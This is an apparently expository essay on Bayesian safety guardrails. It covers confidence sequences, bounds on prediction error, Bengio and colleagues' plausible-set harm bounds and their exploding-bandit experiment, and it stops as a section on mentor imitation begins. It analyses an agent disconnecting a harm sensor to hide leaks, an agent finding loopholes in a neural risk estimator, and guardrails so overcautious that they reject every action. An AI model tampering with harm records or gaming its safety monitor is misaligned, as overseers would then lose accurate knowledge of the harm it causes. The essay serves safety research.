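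Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call the ratio of prior to posterior weight at the truth a martingale, and *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) makes the same claim for any such ratio. Strictly, the ratio may be only a supermartingale. For instance, if every ball is red, the first draw lowers the ratio for the true theory from 1 to 1/2 in every run. The guarantee still holds, because Ville's inequality requires only a supermartingale.

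### How do these sets differ from credible intervals?

If the truth is drawn from the learner's prior, 95 per cent credible intervals contain it 95 per cent of the time on average. But coverage can be poor for particular truths, and the errors for a fixed truth accumulate as the learner keeps checking the intervals.

Suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's heads probability, which is actually 0.7, and tosses the coin forever. The learner's 95 per cent credible interval will exclude 0.7 infinitely often, by the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest swings of an average. But the confidence sequence has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever excluding 0.7.

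This stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. If 700 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, the credible interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.73, while the confidence sequence gives about 0.65 to 0.75. (Here the ratio compares prior and posterior densities, since each single value has a prior weight of zero.)

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call their prior a "working prior" because they don't assume that the contents of the urn were drawn from it. The contents are fixed, and only the order of the draws is random. The guarantee holds for any prior that gives every theory positive weight, as long as the observer chooses it without looking at the data. A prior concentrated near the truth gives the narrowest sets, and a badly wrong one gives wider sets that are still valid. They recommend a uniform prior for an observer who has no idea what the truth is.

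The guarantee also holds when an agent uses earlier results to choose what to sample. Credible intervals can lose their usual coverage in that case, as Du and colleagues found with Thompson sampling.

### A limit on total prediction error

The learner can still predict well if the truth's weight stays low. Each observation multiplies that weight by P(z | past, T) / M(z | past). If we take logarithms and add up the first n observations, we get

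ln w(T | n observations) − ln w(T) = Σ ln [P(zᵢ | past, T) / M(zᵢ | past)].

When T is true, the expected value of each term on the right, given the past, is the relative entropy between the true forecast and the learner's forecast. On the left, the posterior weight can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed zero. Therefore

expected total relative entropy ≤ ln [1 / w(T)].

This holds for every n, so it holds for all time. Prediction errors raise the log of the truth's weight on average, and that weight cannot exceed 1.

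If the truth has a prior weight of 1/1024, the expected total relative entropy is at most ln 1024, or about 6.93 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, relative entropy is at least twice the square of the total variation distance, so each step where that distance is above 0.1 adds more than 0.02 nats to the total. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most 6.93/0.02, or about 347.

| Error in total variation above | Relative entropy used per step, at least | Expected number of such steps, at most |
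|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 nats | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 nats | 347 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 nats | 34,657 |

The limit grows only with the logarithm of the inverse prior weight. If the prior weight is one in a million, the expected total is at most 13.8 nats, which allows about 691 steps with an error above 0.1. The prior weight and the floor have both fallen by a factor of about a thousand, but the limit on total error has only doubled.

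If the truth is deterministic and the learner always predicts the observation it considers most probable, we can bound the number of mistakes. Whenever the learner is wrong, it gave the actual observation a probability of at most 1/2, so the truth's weight at least doubles. A weight that starts at 1/1024 can double only ten times before it reaches 1, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes in total.

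With random data, even someone who knows the true theory makes mistakes, so we count only the learner's extra mistakes. For yes-or-no observations, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least ε, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most the total relative entropy divided by ε. For example, if the true theory is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and its prior weight is 1/1024, the learner makes on average at most about 35 more mistakes than someone who knows that probability, however many times the coin is tossed.

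The same argument works from any later point, with the current posterior weight in place of the prior weight. In the example with a prior weight of 0.01, the truth's posterior weight stays at or above 0.0005 with probability at least 95 per cent. In those runs, the expected future error never exceeds ln 2,000, or about 7.6 nats.

### Merging of opinions

The limit on total error concerns forecasts one step ahead, but in 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about forecasts of the whole future. Suppose every event with positive probability under the truth also has positive probability under the learner's mixture of theories. Then, as observations accumulate, the learner's forecast of all future observations given the past converges to the true one in total variation distance, with probability 1 under the truth.

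If the truth has a prior weight of 0.01, the learner gives every event at least 0.01 times its true probability, so realizability is enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also covers events that no finite amount of data can settle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a learner that observes one raven after another. If all ravens are black under the true theory, the learner's probability that every raven is black tends to 1, although it has seen only finitely many ravens at any time.

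The floor helps explain why opinions merge. With probability 1, the truth's posterior weight converges to a positive limit. If the learner's forecasts kept differing substantially from the true ones, observations would keep changing that weight by substantial factors, so it couldn't converge.

Merging therefore doesn't require the truth to win. In the earlier example of a coin picked at random from two, the true theory's posterior weight tended to only 1/3. But after many tosses, the true theory implies that the coin is almost certainly the one with heads probability 0.7, which is what the rival assumes. The two theories' forecasts then become almost identical.

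The theorem's conclusion can fail if the truth has a prior weight of zero. A learner that spreads its prior evenly over all heads probabilities keeps getting better at predicting the next toss. But it always gives probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.7, even when 0.7 is the true heads probability. The learner's beliefs therefore merge with the truth about the next few tosses but not about the whole future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that no learner's beliefs can merge with the truth about the whole future for every possible coin.

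### What an agent learns about its own policy

Merging also makes an agent's expectations about its own future accurate. If a policy's value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's estimate of it differs from the true value by at most the total variation distance between the agent's forecast of the future and the true distribution.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* combines this with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to prove on-policy value convergence. If the class of environments is countable and the true environment has positive prior weight, then for any policy the agent follows, the gap between the policy's estimated and true value tends to zero with probability 1.

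The agent's policy may still be bad, because the theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. The myopic agent that gave up on the better arm correctly expects 0.5 per round from the other arm, and the seller who converges to an uninformative price correctly predicts sales at that price.

The limit on total error also covers only on-path predictions, which are the forecasts for the actions the agent takes. If the agent never opens the valve in the earlier example, any error in its forecast of what would happen if it did, however large, adds nothing to the total.

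### Errors that come late or only once

A limit on the total doesn't determine when the errors occur. The 347 steps in the example could all come at the start, or the learner could predict perfectly for a century before the first of them. A long run of accurate predictions therefore doesn't rule out large errors later.

Some learners keep making occasional errors for an extremely long time. Suppose a learner, like AIXI, gives every computable theory positive prior weight, and the truth is an endless sequence of zeros. The theory that the sequence switches to ones at step 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to describe, so it has a fairly large prior weight, and nothing refutes it before then. The learner must therefore still allow for a switch at that step, and the same problem arises at other steps with short descriptions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that such a learner makes few errors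 in total but converges more slowly than any computable function.

A single action can also use up most of the limit on total relative entropy. In the dangerous valve example, the true risk of an accident is 0.9, but the learner's estimate is only about 0.019 because the true theory has a weight of 0.02. Opening the valve once uses about 3.2 nats, and the limit for a prior weight of 0.02 is 3.9 nats. The agent could predict everything else perfectly for years, open the valve, cause an accident and still be within the limit. The weight of the true theory would rise to about 0.95 only after the accident.

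Errors in estimating smaller risks can use up the total gradually. Suppose an action causes an accident with probability 0.01, but the learner estimates the probability as 0.0001. The error in total variation is less than 0.01, and each such step uses about 0.036 nats. A limit of 6.9 nats allows about 191 of these steps, and the probability of at least one accident over those steps is about 85 per cent.

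Whether a small total error is good enough depends on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues, in their work on imitation, contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. The first agent can make its few large errors and then drive well from then on, but the second may be unable to drive again after its first crash. Cohen and colleagues also point out that earlier formal results on imitation learning all assumed environments that restart.

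The floor is more useful for untried actions, because it limits how much weight the true theory can lose even if the agent has not tested its predictions. If the valve is dangerous and the true theory starts with a weight of 0.02, then with probability at least 95 per cent its weight never falls below 0.001, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore still has access to the correct estimate of the risk, although it may consider the theory that gives this estimate very improbable.

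## How can harm be bounded without knowing which theory is true?

The true theory usually keeps at least a small posterior weight, so the agent still considers the correct estimate of an action's harm probability, but it can't tell which estimate is correct. Bengio and colleagues therefore search for a theory that is both cautious and plausible, and use its harm probability as an upper bound on the true one. Their bounds use different criteria for plausibility.

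Suppose an agent considers five theories, which give these harm probabilities for an action it proposes:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.0120 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |

The products in the last column add up to the average harm probability, about 0.023. A guardrail that compares this average with a threshold of 0.05 lets the agent act, which is a serious mistake if theory 4 or theory 5 is true. Using the highest harm probability on the list, 0.90, would avoid this mistake, but with a long list it would stop the agent from doing almost anything.

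### The bound for i.i.d. data

The estimate in Proposition 3.3 is the harm probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. In the example this is theory 4, so the estimate is 0.30. Under the conditions for posterior dominance, with probability 1 there is a finite time after which the estimate is never below the true harm probability.

Write w(T) and h(T) for the posterior weight and harm probability of the true theory, and w(C) and h(C) for those of the selected, cautious theory. The proof consists of two inequalities:

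w(T) × h(C) ≥ w(C) × h(C) ≥ w(T) × h(T).

The first inequality holds because, from some time onwards, no theory has more weight than the truth. The second holds because C has the largest product. Dividing by w(T) gives h(C) ≥ h(T). The argument doesn't depend on what h measures, and Lemma 3.2 states it for any bounded, nonnegative quantity that the theories estimate, such as the cost of damage up to some maximum.

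This is the same unobservable time as in the result on posterior dominance, so it does not depend on the action. Before then, the estimate can be too low. If theory 5 is true in the example, the correct figure is 0.90, but the rule gives 0.30.

An agent that knew the time had passed wouldn't need the rule, because the theory with the most weight would be the true one and the agent could use its estimate. The rule is useful because it often works earlier. The first inequality requires only that the true theory have at least as much weight as the selected theory, so other theories can have more weight than the true one. In the example, 0.30 is high enough if any of theories 1 to 4 is true.

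The rule can also stay too cautious forever. If an action has no chance of causing harm under the true theory, the true theory's product is zero. Any rival that gives harm a positive probability has a larger product, however little weight it has left, so the rule keeps selecting such a rival. If the true harm probability is instead one in a million, the rule stops selecting a rival that puts it at 0.9 once the odds against that rival pass 900,000 to 1. Starting from even odds, that takes about 170 observations if each provides as much evidence, on average, as a toss of the 0.7 coin did against the fair-coin theory.

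### Replacing the truth's weight with its floor

When the data are not i.i.d., the truth may never have the most weight. The second inequality still holds, however, and dividing it by w(T) gives

h(T) ≤ w(C) × h(C) / w(T).

The agent doesn't know w(T), but with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls below δ times the truth's prior weight (Proposition 4.2). Let p be that prior weight. Replacing w(T) with its floor gives Proposition 4.3: with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

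h(T) ≤ [the largest product of weight and harm probability] / (δ × p).

If p = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.01 and the bound is 0.012/0.01, or 1.2. This bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues call the proposition a weak bound and note that its value can be far above 1.

The bound is high because it divides every theory's product by the lowest weight the true theory is likely to reach. Theory 1 has 60 times that weight, so its harm probability of 0.001 becomes 0.06. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would reject the action even if the other four theories gave it no chance of causing harm.

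The same division works for the average, which is at least as large as any single product. In the example it gives 0.023/0.01, or 2.3, an even looser bound. But an agent that can compute only the average can still obtain a guarantee by using a much lower threshold. To keep the true harm probability at or below 0.05 here, the agent would have to reject every action with an average above 0.0005.

### The plausible set

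Excluding implausible theories and leaving the estimates of the others unchanged gives a better bound. The theories are ranked from highest to lowest posterior weight. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all theories ranked above it, where α is a chosen number between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.05, theory 3 belongs to the set, because its weight of 0.10 is more than 0.05 × 0.95. Theory 4 doesn't, because its weight of 0.04 is less than 0.05 × 0.99, and neither does theory 5. The highest harm probability in the set is therefore 0.01. With α = 0.005, theories 4 and 5 each need a weight of only about 0.005, so both belong to the set and the highest harm probability is 0.90. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 therefore accepts the action when α = 0.05 and rejects it when α = 0.005.

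The top theory always belongs to the set. The weights never rise and the running total never falls as we move down the ranking, so once one theory fails the test, all those below it fail too.

The set is also finite, even if the list of theories is infinite. Each member accounts for at least a fraction α of the running total, so each one after the first multiplies that total by at least 1/(1 − α). The total starts at 0.60 in the example and can't exceed 1, so the set has at most 10 members if α = 0.05 and at most 102 if α = 0.005.

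According to Proposition 4.4, if α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory belongs to the plausible set at all times. With that probability, its weight never falls below δ × p and so always exceeds α. Because the running total can't exceed 1, a weight above α is enough to pass the test.

Bengio and colleagues call this result "true theory dominance", as they do the i.i.d. result. But in the i.i.d. case the true theory eventually outweighs all its rivals combined, while here it is only guaranteed to be in a finite set of theories, where it could have the lowest weight, such as 1 per cent.

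Proposition 4.5 follows immediately. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability in the plausible set is at least the true one at every time and for every action.

In the example δ × p is 0.01, so α = 0.005 meets the condition and α = 0.05 does not. The bound with 95 per cent confidence is therefore 0.90. A larger α gives a lower bound but a weaker guarantee, because the proposition limits the probability that the truth ever leaves the set only to α/p:

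| α | Theories in the set | Bound on harm | Probability that the truth ever leaves the set, if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 to 5 | 0.90 | at most 2.5% |
| 0.02 | 1 to 4 | 0.30 | at most 10% |
| 0.05 | 1 to 3 | 0.01 | at most 25% |
| 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 0.002 | no guarantee |

The agent has to choose α before it sees the data. If it computed all four bounds and then picked the most convenient one, these percentages would no longer apply.

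### One guarantee for all times and actions

As long as the truth stays in the plausible set, the bound in Proposition 4.5 is correct for every action, including those the agent has never tried. The agent can therefore compare a million actions and take the one with the lowest bound without adding to the 5 per cent risk of failure. If each bound had its own separate 5 per cent chance of being too low, picking the lowest would tend to select one that was too low.

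However, if the truth leaves the set, the bounds for many actions may be too low at once. The risks of the actions that the guardrail accepts also add up. If it accepts only actions with a bound of at most 0.001, the probability of harm over 100 actions is at most 0.05 + 100 × 0.001, or 15 per cent. A third of that comes from δ, so an agent that could cause a catastrophe would need a much smaller δ, and therefore a smaller α.

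### How small must α be?

The agent knows the prior weight of every theory but not which theory is true, so it doesn't know p, the true theory's prior weight. If the list of theories is finite, the agent can use the smallest prior weight in place of p. If the list is infinite, the prior weights come arbitrarily close to zero, so no single α is small enough for every theory that might be true.

The guarantee covers only a true theory with a prior weight above α/δ, and fewer than δ/α theories have that much weight. With α at one in a million and δ = 0.05, that is fewer than 50,000 theories. If the agent assigns a prior weight of 2^−k to a theory whose description takes k bits, the guarantee then covers only theories with descriptions of up to 15 bits, less than two characters of ordinary text.

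Bengio notes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the results assume a sufficiently broad prior. A broader prior is more likely to include the true theory, but it also divides the same total weight among more theories. The true theory's share will therefore probably be smaller, which requires a smaller α.

If α is too large, the plausible set can exclude theories that fit the data as well as any other. For example, if a committee has 1,000 members whose theories all have the same posterior weight, setting α = 0.005 limits the set to 200 of them, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. If the prior weights were also equal, the agent would need α below 0.00005 for 95 per cent confidence, and the set would then include the whole committee.

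The agent can avoid relying on the unknown p by using the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which drop a theory once its posterior weight falls to δ times its prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability among the remaining theories is then also a valid bound.

Suppose theories 1 to 5 had prior weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With δ = 0.05, the agent drops theory 5 because its weight has fallen from 0.4 to 0.01, below the limit of 0.02. It keeps theory 4, so the bound is 0.30. The agent would need α below 0.005 to cover all five theories with the plausible set. Theory 5 would then stay in the set, and the bound would be 0.90.

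The theories dropped under this rule never have more than δ of the posterior weight between them, because each one's posterior weight is at most δ times its prior weight, and the prior weights add up to at most 1. *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) makes this point about the same kind of set. The weight excluded by the plausible set has no such limit, and in the committee example it is 80 per cent.

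But comparing theories with their own prior weights removes the protection the prior offers against far-fetched theories. A theory with a prior weight of one in a billion stays under consideration until the data count against it. If it differs from the true theory only about an untried action, its posterior weight falls below the limit only if the true theory's does too. So if the list contains a theory that fits all the data but predicts disaster after that action, the bound for the action will probably stay near 1 until the agent tries it. The plausible set excludes such a theory if the theory's weight is low enough, but it may exclude the true theory for the same reason.

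### Overcaution

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is overcaution. Some simple theories may fit a dataset of any size and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. Their propositions limit how far the bound can fall below the true harm probability, but not how far it can exceed it. In the example, if theory 1 is true, the bound of 0.90 is 900 times the true harm probability.

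Using the highest harm probability is also a problem if some plausible theory predicts harm whatever the agent does. Suppose theory 5 gives a harm probability of 0.90 for every action, including doing nothing. As long as theory 5 is in the plausible set, the guardrail rejects every action, even though doing nothing would be no safer if theory 5 were true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a system that compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent. The system estimates the log odds of harm if it releases an answer, subtracts the log odds of harm if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the difference is above a threshold. If the probability of harm from releasing the answer is 0.023, the average from the example, the difference is about 0.15 nats when the probability of harm under silence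 is 0.02 and about 5.5 nats when it is 0.0001.

That guardrail uses an approximation to the posterior average instead of the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. This avoids much of the overcaution but gives up the bound on harm under the true theory. The 2026 paper states its safety result relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. If theory 4 were true, the average of 0.023 would be 13 times too low, even though it would be a correct posterior estimate.

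### The cost of computing the bound

Bengio and colleagues note that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. The agent can estimate the average harm probability by drawing theories at random according to their posterior weights and averaging their harm probabilities. With 100 draws, it misses theory 5 about 37 per cent of the time. If the other theories appear in proportion to their weights, the estimated average is then about 0.014 instead of 0.023, but the highest harm probability found is 0.30 instead of 0.90. The agent needs about 300 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding theory 5, and about 30,000 for the same chance of finding a theory with a weight of 0.0001.

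Bengio suggests training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior, so that the agent can compute estimates quickly when it has to act. The search could sample theories at a low or gradually falling temperature, which concentrates the samples on the highest-scoring ones. Complete theories may be too large to handle, so Bengio hopes for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before they do something dangerous.

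Bengio also argues that more computing power would make this approach safer, because the estimates would approach the exact posterior without new data. This would reduce approximation error, but it wouldn't lower the exact bound. The bound of 0.90 in the example is already exact, so lowering it would take evidence against theory 5, a different prior or a weaker guarantee.

*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) shows that one kind of approximation error leaves the guarantee intact when the agent compares each theory's posterior weight with its prior weight. The posterior weight divided by the prior weight equals the probability of the data under that theory divided by their average probability under all theories. Calculating this average usually takes too much computation, but standard methods of approximate inference provide a lower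 limit on it. If the agent uses the lower limit instead, it keeps some theories too long but never drops one too early. For example, if the limit is half the true average, the agent drops a theory when its weight has fallen to 1/40 of its prior weight instead of 1/20. Keeping these extra theories may make the bound higher.

Mistakes in the search for the most alarming theory are more dangerous, because the bound is too low if the agent overlooks it. Bengio also suggests that an agent might learn to find loopholes in a neural network that estimates risk. Under Proposition 4.5, the agent can search through any number of actions, but only if the guardrail computes the bound exactly. If the bound is approximate, an agent searching for actions that pass the guardrail may find ones whose risk the network underestimates.

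### Recorded harm and actual harm

Even with exact computation, the data may not show which of two meanings of "harm" is correct. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that make the same predictions except about harm. The harm variable is 1 under the first theory when harm has occurred, and under the second when the recording process registers harm. As long as the recording process works, both theories give the data the same probability, so the odds between them stay at their prior value.

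Suppose an agent runs a plant where a sensor records leaks. The actual-harm theory has a prior weight of 0.2 and the recorded-harm theory has 0.6. The agent proposes to disconnect the sensor and raise the pressure, which would cause a leak with probability 0.9. The probability of harm is 0.9 under the actual-harm theory but 0.001 under the recorded-harm theory, because a disconnected sensor almost never registers a leak.

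While the sensor works, both theories describe the data correctly, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. If one stays above δ times its prior weight, so does the other. With δ = 0.05 and α below 0.01, both theories therefore stay in the plausible set with probability at least 95 per cent. The bound for the proposed action is then at least 0.9, and the guardrail rejects it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that if tampering with the record counts as harm, an agent could avoid the first instance of tampering this way, no matter when the opportunity arises.

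The guardrail has to stop the agent the first time it tries to disconnect the sensor, because the data become misleading afterwards. Suppose the agent disconnects it and a leak goes unrecorded. The probability of an empty record was 0.1 under the actual-harm theory and 0.999 under the recorded-harm theory, so the odds against the actual-harm theory rise from 3:1 to about 30:1. After a second unrecorded leak, they are about 300:1. The learner becomes more confident each time that running the plant without the sensor is safe, even though it has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

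Useless theories can survive in the same way. For example, a theory might fit every record but imply that opening a window causes harm that no sensor can register. The data can't refute either this theory or the actual-harm theory, and if the window theory is in the plausible set, the guardrail will keep the windows shut. The agent can exclude the window theory and keep the actual-harm theory only if it gave the window theory a much lower prior weight and chose a value of α that separates the two.

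## How did the harm bounds perform when they were tested?

Testing a harm bound directly requires knowing the true harm probability and computing the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues did this with a simulated bandit that explodes when a reward is too high. In a separate check, their bound was at least as high as the true harm probability more often than the theory guarantees, but with a large α it was usually too low for the most dangerous actions.

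### The exploding bandit

The agent can choose among 10 arms. Each arm has ten features, each randomly set to 0 or 1 and visible to the agent. A hidden vector of ten random 0s and 1s determines which features add to the reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both its features and the hidden vector have a 1, and the actual reward is normally distributed around that mean with a variance of 1. For example, an arm with 1s in positions 1, 3, 4 and 8 has a mean reward of 2 if the hidden vector has 1s in positions 3, 4 and 9.

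There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden vectors. The agent starts with equal weight on each and updates these weights after every reward. It picks each arm with probability proportional to e raised to half the reward it expects from that arm. An arm with an expected reward 2 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes, the agent dies and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set this threshold at the mean reward of the best arm. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

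The data are not i.i.d., because each reward changes the agent's posterior, which changes its probability of picking each arm next. Those probabilities depend only on the recorded past, so they still cancel in Bayes' rule.

### Small risks over 25 steps

The best arm is also the most dangerous. Its reward exceeds its own mean half the time, so its harm probability is 0.5. All the means are whole numbers, so the other arms can have only a few different harm probabilities, depending on how far their means fall below the best one. The table shows what happens to an agent that uses the same arm throughout an episode, if the best arm has a mean reward of 4:

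| Mean reward of the arm | Harm probability per step | Probability of death within 25 steps | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 99% | 19 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44% | 38 |
| 1 | 0.0013 | 3% | 25 |
| 0 | 0.00003 | 0.08% | 0 |

The arm with the highest expected total reward kills the agent in 44 per cent of episodes. Mean reward is therefore a poor measure of safety here, even though death cuts off all later rewards.

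A guardrail that limits the risk of each action can still allow a large risk over a whole episode. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action had a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of death over 25 steps would be

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

To keep the probability of death below 5 per cent, the limit per step has to be about 0.002 over 25 steps and about 0.00005 over 1,000 steps.

### The four guardrails

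Before each step, the guardrail checks every arm against a rejection threshold C, and the agent chooses among the arms that pass. If none pass, the episode ends without a death. Bengio and colleagues compared four estimates:

- the harm probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability (Proposition 3.3);
- the highest harm probability in the plausible set (Proposition 4.5), for various values of α;
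- the average harm probability, weighted by the posterior;
- the true harm probability, which a real agent would not know.

They call the last one the "cheating" guardrail. It shows how many deaths would remain if the estimates were perfect.

The guarantee for the first estimate doesn't apply, because the data are not i.i.d. and the theories may not be distinct. For instance, in about 4 per cent of episodes, two of the ten features belong to exactly the same arms. If only one of the two is rewarded, no sequence of rewards can reveal which one, but this doesn't affect the harm estimates.

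### Deaths and rewards

Bengio and colleagues measured deaths and mean rewards over 10,000 episodes for different values of the rejection threshold C. The cheating guardrail had no deaths when C was small enough, but its death rate was moderately high at C = 0.1. This guardrail makes no estimation errors, so all of these deaths come from risks that the threshold permits.

The arms' whole-number means limit that death rate. At C = 0.1 the cheating guardrail rejects every arm whose mean is within 1 of the best. The most dangerous arms it accepts have a harm probability of 0.023, so at most 44 per cent of episodes can end in death, compared with 93 per cent at a constant risk of 0.1. The guardrail would accept the same arms at any C between 0.023 and 0.158.

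The guardrail based on the posterior average also had no deaths when C was small, but had some when C was larger. Even 10,000 episodes without a death are compatible with a death probability of up to about 0.03 per cent.

The results for the guardrail based on the plausible set depend on α as well as C. On the same record of rewards, lowering α can only make the guardrail stricter. At α = 1, it uses only the theory with the most weight. If α is small enough for the true theory to stay in the set, the guardrail accepts only arms that the cheating guardrail would also accept.

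A 95 per cent guarantee requires a very small α, as it did for the committee of 1,000 equally credible members. Here α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Proposition 4.5 guarantees nothing for any α above 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

With such a small α, the plausible set contains all 1,024 vectors at the first step, so the guardrail evaluates each arm using the vector that makes it most dangerous. Suppose the guardrails are given the explosion threshold, which is 4, and C = 0.1. An arm with five features could have a mean reward of 5, which would give it a harm probability of 0.84. Only arms with at most two features pass the check. In more than half of such episodes, no arm qualifies, so the guardrail rejects all ten and the episode ends before the agent acts.

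The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 does the same at the first step, because the weights are equal and the vector with the highest harm probability therefore has the largest product. The posterior average is much more permissive. It gives an arm with four features a harm probability of about 0.08, so it accepts every arm with up to four features, and about 99 per cent of episodes contain at least one such arm.

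An episode that ends this way counts as one without a death, so the death rate alone doesn't show whether a guardrail finds safe arms or rejects everything. The mean reward helps tell the two apart because an agent that never acts earns nothing.

If the agent does get started, the guardrail with the 95 per cent guarantee relaxes slowly. Suppose a false vector gets an arm's mean wrong by 1. Each use of that arm provides an average of 0.5 nats of evidence against the vector, about six times as much as a toss of the 0.7 coin did against the fair-coin theory. Even if the true vector ends up with nearly all the weight, the false one stays in the plausible set until the odds against it pass about 20,000 to 1, which takes about 20 uses of the arm, or most of an episode.

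### Was the bound above the true harm probability?

Because deaths only indirectly measure whether the bound in Proposition 4.5 is correct, Bengio and colleagues also compared the bound with the true harm probability. For this test, the agent picked arms uniformly at random and the guardrail rejected nothing, so the comparison included arms that a working guardrail would have rejected.

The bound was at least as high as the true harm probability more often than the proposition guarantees. This is easy to achieve when α is large, because the guaranteed rate, 1 − 1,024α, falls as α rises. It is about 95 per cent at α = 0.00005, about 49 per cent at α = 0.0005, and zero once α reaches 1/1,024.

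With a large α, however, the bound usually underestimated the harm probability of actions whose true harm probability was 0.5. These are the arms with the highest reward and the highest risk. The result is consistent with the proposition, which gives no guarantee for an α that large.

The first step shows how this can happen. With α = 0.5 and equal weights, the plausible set contains only two of the 1,024 vectors, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Let the explosion threshold be 4 again, treat the two vectors as random draws, and consider two arms with five features each:

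- The first arm has a true mean of 4, so its harm probability is 0.5. A random vector gives it a mean of at least 4 with probability 6/32, so both vectors put it too low about 66 per cent of the time.
- The second arm has a true mean of 1, so its harm probability is 0.0013. A random vector gives it a mean of at least 1 with probability 31/32, so both vectors put it too low only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

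If one of the ten arms is like the first and nine are like the second, the bound is high enough for about 93 per cent of actions picked uniformly at random. The failures are all on the arm that has an even chance of killing the agent. If the agent picked that arm every time, the bound would be high enough only 34 per cent of the time. An agent that seeks reward will tend to pick such arms more often as it learns which ones give high rewards, so a success rate measured under a uniform policy can overstate how well the bound works for the policy that the guardrail is supposed to restrain.

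An underestimate is dangerous only when it makes the guardrail accept an action it should reject. If the bound for the best arm is 0.16 instead of 0.5, a guardrail with C = 0.1 still rejects the arm. Here, the guardrail would accept the arm only if both vectors gave it a mean of 2 or less, which happens about 25 per cent of the time. A useful test would therefore report how often the guardrail accepts actions whose true harm probability is above C, separately for each level of true harm.

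### What the experiment leaves untested

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in toy settings where they could do the Bayesian calculations exactly, and they describe the results as consistent with the theory. Exact calculation rules out a poor approximation of the posterior, so any failure must come from the bound or the choice of α. Tests in these settings also show how much reward the agent gives up for safety, which the propositions don't specify.

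But the setting favours Bayesian methods in several ways. The true vector is always among the candidates, and the experimenters draw it from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. Over many episodes, the posterior average's errors for different vectors therefore tend to cancel, which might not happen elsewhere. (They need not cancel exactly, because the explosion threshold depends on the hidden vector and the agent's updates use only the rewards.) The case for a pessimistic bound is strongest when the prior gave the truth little weight, but here the prior gives all 1,024 vectors equal weight.

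The agent can also get evidence about danger without being harmed. It knows that high rewards cause explosions, so it can use moderate rewards from one arm to estimate how dangerous that arm is, and shared features to estimate the danger of other arms. An agent that has never opened a certain valve may have no such evidence. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a different Bayesian design for dangers that past rewards have not revealed. Its agent considers a large negative reward possible, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long series of high rewards, the agent becomes averse to novel schemes.

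Each episode lasts only 25 steps, so the experiment tests very little of a guarantee that is supposed to hold for all time. It also does not test whether a neural network could approximate the bound well enough, because a computer can update all 1,024 weights after each reward. A co-author who introduced the work of Bengio and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, described it as "basically maths plus some toy experiments". The work assumes access to a Bayesian oracle, a system that can infer the posterior and estimate the probability of harm. The co-author expected readers to object that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part, and agreed with them.

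## What can an agent do when the plausible theories disagree?

A guardrail can only reject actions, and in the bandit experiment the strictest guardrails often rejected all ten arms. Rejecting an action also provides no evidence, so the theories that disagreed about it will still disagree next time. An agent can avoid both problems if it can hand the decision to a trusted, competent party, called a mentor. The agent then sees what the mentor does in that situation without having to risk harm to find out.

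Choosing an action also demands less of a mentor than approving one. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) notes that a mentor might fail to recognise a dangerous plan, even if we would trust the same mentor never to carry it out by accident.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The simplest way to use a mentor is to copy one. In their work on imitation, Cohen and colleagues study an agent with a countable list of models of the mentor, each giving the probability of every action in every situation. The agent updates the weights of these models by Bayes' rule, counting only the mentor's choices as evidence, so its own actions can't mislead it about the mentor.

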